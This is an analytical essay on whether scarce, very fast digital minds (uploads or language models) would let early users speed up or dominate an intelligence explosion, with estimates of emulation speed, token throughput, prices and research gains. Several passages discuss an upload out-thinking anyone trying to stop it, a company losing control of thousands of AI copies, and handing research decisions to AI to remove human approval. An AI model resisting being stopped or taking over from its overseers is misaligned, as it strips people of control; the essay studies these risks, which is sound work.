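# Whether early access to fast digital minds would shape the course of an intelligence explosion

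## The question and the argument behind it

Some future minds may run on computers and think many times faster than people do. The first of them may also be scarce, either because each one needs a very large and expensive computer or because their owners keep them to themselves. If such minds can do research, especially on building better minds, the people who have them first stand to gain. The question is whether they would gain only the brief advantage that any new machine gives its first buyers, or gain a lasting one and steer the rapid growth in AI capability that could follow. Futurists first made the argument about copied human brains, but it now applies at least as well to AI systems, which do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

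### The terms

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer. The term covers both uploads and AI systems. An upload is a copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to run as software. Researchers call the copying process whole brain emulation. An AI system may instead work on principles that have nothing to do with brains. To count as a digital mind, a system has to be able to do a skilled person's thinking, so a chess program does not qualify, however fast it is.

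The speed-up factor of a digital mind is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking it does in one hour of clock time. Subjective time is clock time multiplied by that factor. It measures how much thinking gets done, whether or not the mind is conscious. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of subjective time over a year.

Early access means using a fast digital mind while few others can use one of the same quality. The access window runs from the first such use until the same capability is cheap and widely available.

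Writers define an intelligence explosion in two ways. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it by its outcome, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by its pace, as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. The definition by pace is more useful for a question about head starts because it leaves open how far the process goes. A burst of progress that fades after eighteen months could still matter enormously to whoever was ahead when it began.

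### Good's feedback idea, and three ways to surpass people

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes and analyzes Good's passage in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010).

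Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that people could have designed, including itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. This reasoning does not establish how large each improvement would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, identifies this as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He calls it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. If these returns shrink quickly, repeated self-improvement adds little ability.

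Chalmers distinguishes Good's loop from a second one, which he calls the speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are themselves digital minds running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years of clock time. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. Speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year, but the laws of physics forbid that, and Sotala notes that the time it takes to build the computers could stall the process well before then. The two loops are logically independent, since minds could get faster without getting cleverer, or the other way round.

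In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a related distinction between three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction when they write of AI systems that "outnumber, outpace, and outperform" people.

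A fast upload belongs to the first form, and its owner can partly reach the second by making copies. Neither speed nor copying automatically produces the third. If a mediocre mathematician were uploaded and given ten thousand years to think, she would still be a mediocre mathematician. Much of the argument about early access concerns whether speed and numbers are enough to start Good's loop.

### One wealthy upload

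Franco Cortese, a futurist and life-extension advocate affiliated with the Institute for Ethics & Emerging Technologies, makes the purest case for early access. The institute published his essay "Is Price Performance the Wrong Measure for a Coming Intelligence Explosion?" The Lifeboat Foundation has another version, *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, which its *About* page for Cortese dates to 31 May 2013. WBE stands for whole brain emulation and AGI for artificial general intelligence, by which Cortese means a general-purpose AI whose design is not based on the brain in any way.

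Cortese criticizes Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, two of the best-known forecasters of machine intelligence. By his account, both date the explosion by price-performance, the computing power that a unit of money buys. Kurzweil's marker is the year in which $1,000 buys enough processing power to simulate a human brain. Cortese thinks this tacitly assumes that there will not be much of an explosion until the average person can afford to take part. But if one mind on one machine can set off the explosion, the date depends on the total power of the biggest computer that a single buyer can assemble, whatever it costs.

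Cortese starts from hardware. Kurzweil put the brain's processing power at 20 quadrillion calculations per second, and Cortese holds that the supercomputers of 2013 had already passed that figure. On Kurzweil's schedule, ordinary buyers would get that much power in 2019, so a rich person who moved onto such a supercomputer in 2013 would have had an access window of about six years.

The usual reply is that hardware was never the obstacle. Chalmers, for one, thinks the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI is software, since nobody had found the right algorithms when he wrote. Cortese's answer is the most original part of the essay. He argues that engineers must know how to build a mind to make an AGI, but not to make an upload, because they would be copying a mind that already exists. He calls this blind replication. Someone can reproduce an unfamiliar machine without knowing what it is for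 by copying the arrangement of its parts, as long as each copied part behaves as the original did. For a brain, the parts are neurons or small clusters of them. Cortese relies here on the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who argued that a faithful simulation of the low-level components would also reproduce the higher functions. On this view, what engineers lack is good enough neurobiological models of how single neurons work, rather than cheaper chips or a theory of intelligence.

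Electronic signals travel roughly a million times as fast as signals between neurons, and Cortese concludes that an upload would experience time a million times faster than a person. His readers immediately pointed out that signal speed and thinking speed are different things.

Finally, Cortese considers what the upload could do. It could try to design an AGI, improve its own mind, look for better kinds of computer, or invest money to speed up whichever technologies an explosion depends on. Uploading would not have to arrive long before AGI. In Cortese's example it comes one week earlier, and in that week the upload does many lifetimes of work while its biological competitors get five working days. So the fastest way to get AGI may be to upload somebody first and let that person build it.

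Cortese also expects a wealthy individual who wants the upload for himself to do this, rather than a government or company. An organisation that replicates a brain without understanding how it works cannot tune the product, vouch for its safety or patent a mechanism it cannot describe. Those problems would not worry the individual, but Cortese expects governments and firms to try it only if a rival has already begun.

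The essay is also weakest on blind replication. A reader who signed as p1esk commented on the Lifeboat Foundation's posting (2013) that people who do not understand a thing have to copy more of its detail, because they cannot tell which details matter. More detail requires finer scans and more computing. According to Sotala, Sandberg and Bostrom, on whom Cortese relies for the principle, put the most likely requirement for running an upload at ordinary human speed between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second. That is between 50 and 500 million times Kurzweil's figure. If they are right, the supercomputers of 2013 were far too slow, and the claim that only neurobiology stood in the way was wrong.

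The other weakness, which Cortese recognizes, is that self-modification is one of the upload's main advantages, yet nobody can safely modify a system that nobody understands. He proposes that the upload use trial and error, copying itself, changing the copy, watching what happens and keeping whatever works. He adds that some changes, such as denser connections between neurons, might need only an understanding of neurons. Sotala describes the same procedure, with thousands or even millions of trial copies. It could work in principle, but the scenario begins with a supercomputer just large enough for one brain, which has no room for a second.

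Cortese grants that an early intelligence explosion might bring cures for disease and end other miseries, but he judges that the danger outweighs these benefits. He writes that the scenario would allow one person to "have the power to determine the fate of humanity", and he suspects that the upload could defeat any attempt by people thinking at ordinary speed to stop it. In a companion piece, IEET's *Substrate Independence 101*, he compares a single superintelligence to a new god and asks his readers not to make one.

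The following year, Cortese (2014) proposed a remedy in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*. He grants that being first to build a self-improving AI would be "a palpable and definitive advantage", and for that reason wants nobody to have it. His AI would improve itself in increments. At each one it would devise a test of whether humans were still its equals, then raise human intelligence to match before going any further. But an AI that has to redesign the human nervous system at every step will lose to one that does not, and Cortese himself concedes that software can change itself far more easily than brains can. He took the first user's advantage seriously, and seems to have thought that only a remedy on this scale could cancel it.

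### The arithmetic

The numbers in the 2013 essay contain a mistake that others have repeated. At a speed-up factor of one million, one hour of real time allows a million hours of thinking, which is about 114 years at 8,766 hours per year. The table compares Cortese's figures with the correct ones and gives the speed-up factor that each of his figures would require.

| Clock time | Subjective years, Cortese | Subjective years at a factor of one million | Factor that Cortese's figure would require |
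|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 million |
| 1 hour | 250 | 114 | 2.2 million |
| 1 day | 6,000 | 2,740 | 2.2 million |
| 1 week | 1,750 | 19,200 | 91,000 |
| 1 month | 75,000 | 83,300 | 900,000 |

The figures for the minute, the hour and the day are consistent with one another but about twice as high as they should be. The figure for the week is plainly a mistake, because it is smaller than the figure for the day. At 250 years an hour, a week would come to 42,000 years. Cortese seems to have multiplied the hourly figure by seven instead of the daily one.

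The hourly figure does not follow from its stated source either. Cortese takes it from a 2011 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, later reprinted in a book, in which Yudkowsky said that such a mind would live through all of history since Socrates every 18 hours. Socrates died about 2,400 years ago, so his remark implies roughly 133 years an hour, which is close to the correct value. At 250 years an hour, 18 hours would cover 4,500 years.

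None of this weakens his argument, which relies most on the figure for a one-week lead. The corrected figure gives eleven times as much thinking time as he claimed. A smaller speed-up factor would weaken the argument. At a factor of 100, a one-week lead gives just under two years of one person's thinking, which is useful but hardly enough to be decisive.

### Five premises

Chalmers recommends writing speculative arguments out as premises, so that opponents can see exactly what they have to deny. Cortese's argument, widened to cover AI systems as well as uploads, comes to this:

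1. Digital minds can run far faster than people.
2. For a time, only a few people or organisations can use them.
3. Speed yields research: more subjective time produces correspondingly more progress in AI.
4. The resulting lead widens faster than others catch up.
5. The lead becomes large enough to decide outcomes.

The list does not include uploads. Cortese's 2013 scenario depended on uploading arriving before AGI, if only by a week, but events since then have made it more likely that AGI will come first. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that those companies use their newest systems internally first. This is a kind of early access, although the owners' decisions limit it as much as price does.

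In Cortese's story, the person with early access is also the fast mind, so the user and the mind want the same things. The change of route removes that guarantee. A company that runs ten thousand copies of an AI system has early access only as long as the system does what the company intends. Chan and colleagues count loss of control over such systems among the main risks of an intelligence explosion. If the company loses control, the advantage may still exist, but the company no longer holds it.

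The argument needs a period in which the same minds are both fast and scarce. Premises 1 and 2 don't guarantee one, even if each is true, because fast minds might exist only after they have become cheap, or scarce minds might be slow. How much a six-year access window matters also depends heavily on whether the minds are sped up by a factor of two or a factor of a million.

The argument depends on premise 3 more than it seems to, but Cortese hardly defends the premise. He counts subjective years and treats them as years of progress. Lloyd Cloer, another reader who commented in 2013, objected that human achievement comes from millions of minds sharing ideas, and that a lone mind on a supercomputer has nobody to share them with. An upload working alone for 19,000 subjective years may therefore make surprisingly little progress.

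Premise 4 requires the leader's progress to feed back into further progress, as in Good's loop, faster than the leader's methods reach everyone else by sale, publication, theft or independent discovery. Premise 5 concerns the size of the lead. In its strongest version, the lead is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, big enough to permit complete world domination. Premise 5 could be true without premise 4 if the lead were enormous on the first day and never needed to grow, as with Cortese's week of 19,000 years.

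### Two conclusions

People draw two conclusions from these premises, often without noticing that they differ. The first is that early users would change the pace or direction of an intelligence explosion, and the second is that they would dominate it.

Suppose an upload designs a working AGI in a week of clock time, someone steals the design the next day, and a dozen groups are running it within a few months. Early access has then brought the intelligence explosion forward by years, but the person who had it is no more powerful than anyone else with the design. So even if early access would speed up the explosion, it might not give the person who had it more power than others.

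An early user can also change the direction of an intelligence explosion by choosing which problems the fast minds work on, and so which results arrive first. Chan and colleagues worry, for example, that AI systems capable in biology could arrive before adequate safeguards against their misuse. An early user who put the safeguards first would affect later developments, even if the lead disappeared within a year.

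Roughly, the first conclusion needs premises 1 to 3, and the second needs all five. If a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, she should put the chance that the first three are all true at 51%, and the chance that all five are true at 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone with any doubt about the last two premises should think all five are less likely to be true than the first three.

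Cortese moves from a conclusion about timing to one about power with little argument. He concludes at the end of the essay that raw processing power may be a better guide than price-performance to when an explosion will come, and that an upload may be the quicker way to an AGI. Earlier, among the implications, he says that one person could decide the fate of humanity, but he supports this with little besides the size of the speed-up. Some of the standard vocabulary makes it easier to confuse the two conclusions. Sotala explains a "hard takeoff" as a case in which an AGI gathers advantages so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people have time to react, so the term already combines speed with dominance.

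Chan and colleagues distinguish the danger of progress outrunning society's ability to adapt from the danger of eroding checks on power. They argue that those checks work only while no state, company or branch of government can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that an explosion might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But they also say that the spread of capabilities to others could keep the checks in place, in which case progress would accelerate without anyone becoming dominant.

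## How fast a digital mind could run and what speed costs

Cortese took his speed-up factor of a million directly from the speed of electronic signals. In the version of his essay that the Lifeboat Foundation posted, he reasons that thought consists of physical events in the brain, so a medium in which those events happen faster must think faster. That is hard to dispute, but signal transmission is only one of those events. When a signal arrives, the next neuron has to combine it with thousands of others and then fire or stay silent. A computer running an upload has to calculate that result, so the upload can think no faster than its hardware can do the calculation.

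### Signals and steps

Robin Hanson treats signal speed and computing speed separately in *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of uploads, which he calls ems. In the chapter *Scales*, he writes that signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres per second in nerve fibres and at about half the speed of light in circuit boards. Signals in circuit boards are therefore between one million and 300 million times faster. Cortese's figure of one million is the low end of this range, which applies to the fastest nerve fibres.

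Hanson says the ratio holds only if the computer is as small as a brain, a condition Cortese leaves out. Cortese's upload runs on a supercomputer. A brain is roughly 15 centimetres long, so a signal crossing a machine that fills a 30-metre hall travels 200 times as far. That distance cuts the machine's signalling advantage over the fastest nerve fibres from a factor of about 1.25 million to about 6,000. Cortese's upload would therefore probably have fallen short of a million-fold speedup even if only signalling took time.

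Hanson compares a real neuron, which usually needs at least 20 milliseconds to react, with the fastest electronic circuits, which switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. The speed of an emulation then depends on how many switching cycles a program needs to emulate one firing. If it needs 10,000, the emulation runs about a million times faster than a brain. If it needs ten million, it runs about a thousand times faster. Hanson thinks 10,000 cycles leave room for quite a complex program, so he considers a million-fold speed-up feasible, provided that energy and cooling are cheap enough to use the fastest circuits. On an ordinary processor running at three billion cycles a second, the same 10,000-cycle program would give a speed-up of about 6,000.

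This argument also gives a millionfold speedup, and for a better reason, but it assumes enough hardware to process every neuron at once. If each processor has to process a thousand neurons in turn, the mind runs a thousand times slower.

### How much hardware an upload needs

The estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap cover a wide range because they depend on how much of the brain's detail the simulation has to include. They are given in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is one basic calculation on decimal numbers. A spiking neural network models each neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires. An electrophysiological model also follows the electrical currents through each part of the cell. A model of the metabolome, the set of small molecules in a cell, follows the chemistry as well. Participants in the roadmap's workshop considered these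 three levels the most plausible, according to AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies the future of AI. The first four columns below come from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which reproduces the roadmap's figures. The last column was calculated by division.

| Level of detail | FLOPS for human speed | $1 million buys it (supercomputer trend) | $1 million buys it (commodity trend) | Time a machine of 10^18 FLOPS needs for one subjective second |
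|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 1 second |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2.8 hours |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 116 days |

These requirements are for a mind running at human speed. Running it a million times faster would take a million times as much computing power, or between 10^24 and 10^31 FLOPS. Even at the least demanding level, an upload on the machine Cortese assumed would think at a fiftieth of human speed, so its one-week lead would give it the equivalent of less than three and a half hours of human thinking.

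Adding processors speeds up a digital mind only to the extent that its computation can run in parallel. Sotala points out that recent gains in computing power have come mostly from adding parallel processors, and he cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up as 1/((1−f) + f/n) when a fraction f of a task can run in parallel on n processors. If f is 99%, a thousand processors speed up the task about 91 times, and the speed-up can never exceed 100 times. Brains are massively parallel, so f may be very high for an upload. But Sotala thinks the extra parallel power might go into something other than speed, such as a larger working memory or more trains of thought at once.

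How fast the first upload runs also depends on which technical obstacle is overcome last. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) divide brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the emulation with a body attached, and they find substantial progress in all three since 2008. If computing power is the last obstacle, the first upload will appear as soon as some machine can barely run it, at about human speed or slower. If mapping is the last, computers may already have far more power than one mind needs, and the first upload could be fast from the start. Cortese's scenario requires mapping to be solved well after the other obstacles.

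### Hanson on the price of a faster upload

Hanson claims that the hardware for an upload would cost roughly in proportion to the upload's speed, over a wide range of speeds. Because a brain does many things in parallel, doubling the number of processors would let each one simulate half as many neurons, so the mind would run twice as fast. An hour of clock time would then cost twice as much but contain twice as much thinking, so the cost of a given amount of thinking would stay the same.

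Cost stays nearly proportional to speed up to what Hanson calls the "top cheap" speed. Past it, the owner needs exotic circuits or heavy cooling, and each thought costs more. Each thought also costs more at low speeds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out Hanson's reasoning that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, since it has the same brain to store. If memory costs m per hour and computing costs c per hour for each unit of speed, a mind with speed-up factor s costs m + cs per clock hour, or m/s + c per subjective hour. If m and c are both $1, a subjective hour costs $3 at half human speed, $2 at human speed and $1.10 at ten times human speed.

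Running uploads faster therefore saves money, up to a point. Ten copies at human speed need ten sets of memory, while one copy at ten times the speed needs only one and does as much thinking. An owner with a fixed budget should make each copy as fast as the top cheap speed before paying for another. Speed can also help with coordination. Hanson writes in *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that it would be tempting to have the same very fast em write every part of a large and intricate software project because coordination matters so much there.

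All of this is theory, since nobody has run a human upload. It is possible to time language models.

### Why language models write one token at a time

Language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text, do the AI research work that Chan and colleagues describe. Unlike uploads, they are not copied from a brain. Sotala notes that an efficiently designed AI might need much less computing than an upload, and he cites estimates as low as 10^11 and 10^14 FLOPS. A home computer could supply the first of these. A language model's speed, however, depends more on how quickly the hardware can perform operations in sequence than on the total number of operations.

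A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It runs all the text so far through its network to choose each token, so it must finish one token before starting the next. It reads much faster than it writes because it has all the words of a question from the start and can process them together. Engineers can partly get around the limit on writing by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all in a single pass. This helps most when the text is predictable.

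To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from memory. Suppose, as an invented but realistic example, that the weights needed for one token fill 200 gigabytes and a chip reads five terabytes a second. Reading them takes 40 milliseconds, which limits the chip to 25 tokens a second however quickly it can calculate. Eight chips that each hold an eighth of the weights can read them all in 5 milliseconds.

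But those eight chips have to exchange partial results. If the network has 100 layers and each layer needs two exchanges of five millionths of a second, communication adds one millisecond per token, and the eight chips produce about 167 tokens a second. With eighty chips, the reading time falls to half a millisecond, but the communication time at best stays the same, so they produce at most about 667 tokens a second. That is four times the speed from ten times as many chips, so each token uses two and a half times as much chip time.

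Batching raises the cost of speed further. Once a chip has fetched some weights, it can apply them to a hundred conversations almost as easily as to one, so providers process many customers' requests together. A large batch makes each token cheaper but slows the response to every customer, because the chips have to do the arithmetic for all the conversations and look up the earlier text of each. A provider can serve one customer faster by shrinking the batch or spreading the model over more chips, but either way each chip produces fewer tokens to sell. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a reseller's description of one such service, says the fast setting "allocates more compute" to each request.

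A different kind of chip can ease these limits. Cerebras makes processors the size of a dinner plate with unusually large on-chip memory, so the weights travel a shorter distance. The company claims thousands of tokens per second for a single user and says its systems can be linked to run models with a trillion weights. Customers can already use some of this speed.

### Current speeds and prices

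In February 2026 OpenAI put a small programming model on Cerebras chips, where it generates more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (OpenAI, 2026). By comparison, the standard speed of Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model from Anthropic, was 68.2 tokens a second, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026).

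The small model was less capable than the full-sized one, but OpenAI has since offered a large model at nearly the same speed. Its announcement *Ultrafast mode preview* describes a service on Cerebras chips that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. This is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI opened the preview only to selected customers. Its *Fast mode FAQ* also describes an Ultrafast service for the stronger GPT-6 Astra, again for organisations that have been given access.

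More customers can buy a smaller speed-up called fast mode. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation reports up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its intelligence. The wait before the first token stays much the same. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also reports up to 2.5 times the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives prices per million output tokens.

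| Model | Standard price | Fast price | Price ratio | Speed ratio (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $40 | 2 | 2.5 |

The Opus 4.6 prices come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, the Opus 4.8 prices from the blog post *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, which quotes Anthropic, and the GPT-5.6 Sol prices from OpenAI's *Pricing* list. The same list gives GPT-6 Astra prices of $100 for fast service, $50 for standard service, and $25 for batch service, which is for work that can wait. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its programming tool lists fast output at $40 for the newer Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2.

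Fast tokens cost more than standard ones, though the two would cost the same if Hanson's rule of proportional cost held for language models. The fast services therefore seem to run above their top cheap speed, the highest speed at which cost stays proportional to speed. Batch tokens are half the standard price, which suggests that even the standard service runs above that speed.

Prices are only a rough guide to costs, though. A company can charge impatient customers more because they will pay it, and OpenAI describes its current price for GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional. Anthropic's price for faster output fell from six times the standard price to twice within a few months, for the same advertised gain in speed. Better engineering may explain some of that drop, but commercial judgement probably explains some of it too.

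### From tokens to researchers

Comparing a digital mind with a person requires knowing how many tokens a day's work takes. Chan and colleagues estimate this in the supplement to their paper. Models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat that as one researcher-day, the work a human researcher does in a working day, and allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction.

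Half a million tokens in eight hours is about 17 tokens a second, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second has a speed-up factor of nearly 6. The factor is about 4 at Opus 4.6's standard speed of 68 tokens a second, 43 at Ultrafast's 750, and 58 at 1,000. With the tenfold error in either direction, the factor at 1,000 tokens a second could be anywhere from 6 to nearly 600, and at 68 it could be as low as 0.4, which is slower than a person. Models also work 24 hours a day rather than eight, which triples their output per calendar day. These figures assume that the model spends its time writing rather than waiting for a program or an experiment to finish.

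So premise 1 holds for language models in a modest form. They probably think several times faster than people in ordinary service and tens of times faster on the best hardware. Thinking a million times faster would take 17 million tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second, one agent (a copy of a model that works on its own) would do about 1,200 researcher-days of work during the one-week lead in Cortese's scenario, or roughly five years of one person's work.

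A researcher-day is also cheap. Half a million output tokens cost $25 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price, $50 in fast mode and $12.50 in batch. The actual cost would be higher, because customers also pay for the text the model reads, and Astra cannot yet do everything a good researcher does in a day. Even so, a company with such a model could easily buy a great deal of research labour.

### A few fast minds or many slow ones

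Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. At 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher per day, that is equivalent to 20 million human researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million given the tenfold uncertainty. OpenAI would have to turn away all its customers and use its whole capacity for research to reach any of these numbers.

An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces 8.64 million tokens a day, which is about 17 researcher-days of work. The 10^13 tokens would therefore keep about 1.2 million agents busy, and together they would do about 20 million researcher-days of work a day. OpenAI could instead run a tenth as many agents at 1,000 tokens a second, each doing about 173 researcher-days of work a day. If a token cost the same at either speed, the total would be the same.

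If faster tokens need more hardware, the total shrinks. Current fast-mode prices, if they tracked costs, would suggest that the hardware needed per token doubles each time speed rises 2.5 times. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up requires 5.7 times as much hardware per token. Anthropic's first fast-mode price would suggest a sixfold increase for each 2.5-fold speed-up, in which case a tenfold speed-up requires 90 times as much hardware per token. Nobody has shown that either pattern continues as far as a tenfold speed-up, so the last two rows of this table are illustrations.

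| Speed of each agent | Cost per token | Agents | Researcher-days per day, each | Researcher-days per day, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens/s | 1 | 1.2 million | 17 | 20 million |
| 1,000 tokens/s | 1 | 116,000 | 173 | 20 million |
| 1,000 tokens/s | 2 | 58,000 | 173 | 10 million |
| 1,000 tokens/s | 5.7 | 20,000 | 173 | 3.5 million |
| 1,000 tokens/s | 90 | 1,300 | 173 | 220,000 |

In the 5.7 case, the company gives up more than four-fifths of its research labour to make each agent ten times faster. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the research must be done in sequence.

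It could also mix the two. Suppose it puts a tenth of its hardware into fast agents, which need 5.7 times as much hardware per token, and runs the rest at 100 tokens a second. It then has about 2,000 fast agents for work that cannot be divided and just over a million slower ones for everything else, and its total output falls by only 8%. This is close to Hanson's picture of a very fast em in charge of many slower ones, and it seems more likely than either extreme.

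The whole estimate assumes, as Chan and colleagues state, that expert-level AI systems will cost no more to run than present ones. This may well be wrong for the first such systems. Larger models have more weights to fetch for each token, and models that reason longer use more tokens for the same task. If the first expert-level system cost 100 times as much per token, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000, which is still far more than the thousands Chan and colleagues count at the leading companies. But if the system also generated only 50 tokens a second, there would be about 23,000 agents, each thinking about three times as fast as a person. They would be scarce enough for premise 2, but a one-week lead would give each of them only about 60 researcher-days.

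## How much research a faster mind gets done

A researcher-day measures work put in. A company that buys twenty million of them a day might get proportionally many discoveries, or it might make the same few thousand discoveries repeatedly while its experiments wait for chips. Cortese counted subjective years as years of progress. This is the strongest form of premise 3, and it would be true if thinking were the only part of research that takes time.

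### Speed, numbers and intelligence

Chalmers traces the speed explosion, in which faster minds design faster chips, to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff also discussed what Chalmers calls a population explosion, a rapid rise in the number of artificial researchers.

Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, but he combines the two in one example. Each generation of machines needs two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Ten generations take just under four years of clock time. By then the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so on these assumptions almost all of the early users' gain is in speed.

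In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his 2012 response to Chalmers, the machine intelligence theorist Marcus Hutter considered how a sped-up society would look to its members and to outsiders. If a society of uploads and its laboratories ran a thousand times faster than ours, its members would notice nothing unusual about themselves and would make as many discoveries per subjective year as before. Outsiders would see them complete a thousand years of research in one year.

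But if the laboratories stay in the ordinary world, the society's members wait six subjective weeks for a one-hour test and 250 subjective years for a three-month experiment. How much the society gains from its speed depends on how often it has to wait for the outside world.

### Amdahl's law for a research project

Suppose a project takes a time T, and for a share p of that time it is waiting for somebody to think. Now make the thinker s times faster. The thinking takes pT/s instead of pT, and everything else still takes (1−p)T. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the overall gain:

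gain = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law with thinking in place of the part of a computation that can run in parallel. The table gives the gain for three kinds of project.

| Speed-up factor of the mind | Half thinking (p = 0.5) | 90% thinking | 99% thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100 |

The first two rows are roughly the speeds that language models reach in ordinary service and on the fastest hardware. A project that is half thinking gets most of the possible benefit at the slower of these speeds. Even a project that is 99% thinking speeds up by only another tenth when thinking goes from a thousand to a million times faster, so which of those speeds an upload would reach matters much less than it seemed to.

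Under this formula, Cortese's one-week lead gives much less of an advantage. If 99% of AI research were thinking, his upload would make 100 weeks (just under two years) of ordinary progress in that week, although it would live through 19,000 subjective years. A project that takes people a year would get at least half the benefit of a millionfold speed-up only if all but about 30 seconds of it were thought.

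A fixed delay also changes the speed explosion. In Chalmers's version, the doublings add up to four years. Suppose that building the chips takes up a tenth of the first two years, and that this part never gets shorter. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, but never less than 0.2 years. The first ten take 5.6 years instead of four, and after that speed keeps doubling about every ten weeks. That would still be very fast, but speed would no longer become infinite by any date.

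### What the fast mind has to wait for

Experiments are the obvious delay in AI research. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, then train a large model on whatever worked. Suppose a cycle takes nine months of thinking and a three-month training run. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine months shrink to under seven hours but the run still takes three months, so the cycle goes about four times as fast. In a July 2025 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman expected the largest training runs to stop getting longer by around 2027, which would keep the delay from growing but would not remove it.

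More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because the run is a long series of updates to the model, each starting from the result of the last. The chips also have to exchange data at every step. Making more or better chips takes factories and deliveries, which a fast mind can plan but can't speed up much.

Fast minds also have to wait for people if a company requires a person to approve each large experiment, or lets only people judge whether a result is worth pursuing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on research capacity in this case. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, only people can do the rest, and the company has L units of human labour. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task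 makes up for less of another. If one task cannot make up for another at all (σ = 0), automating 90% of the tasks raises capacity at most tenfold, as Amdahl's law would suggest. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold increase.

An owner who wanted to escape this limit would have to hand the remaining decisions to the minds. Doing so makes early access more valuable but also harder to control, which puts a company that has promised to keep people in charge in a difficult position.

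### More thought for each experiment

The main weakness of Amdahl's law here is that it treats p as fixed. Researchers who could think a thousand times faster would not keep running the same experiments in the same order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies several laws of computing to work shared between people and AI, cites John Gustafson's 1988 answer to Amdahl. Gustafson asked how much larger a job a larger machine could do in the same time, rather than how much sooner it would finish an old one. A fast mind could likewise spend years of subjective time on each experiment and learn more from it.

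AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that abundant AI labour could remove subtle bugs before a run begins, watch each run constantly and stop the hopeless ones early. It could also test ideas at smaller scale, or work on improvements that need no large experiment, such as better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Some of the researchers thought the effect would be small. The researchers' estimates put overall AI progress at 2 to 20 times its present pace, though they stressed how unsure they were. By Amdahl's formula, if thinking became practically instantaneous, speedups in that range would imply that between 50% and 95% of research time is now spent thinking.

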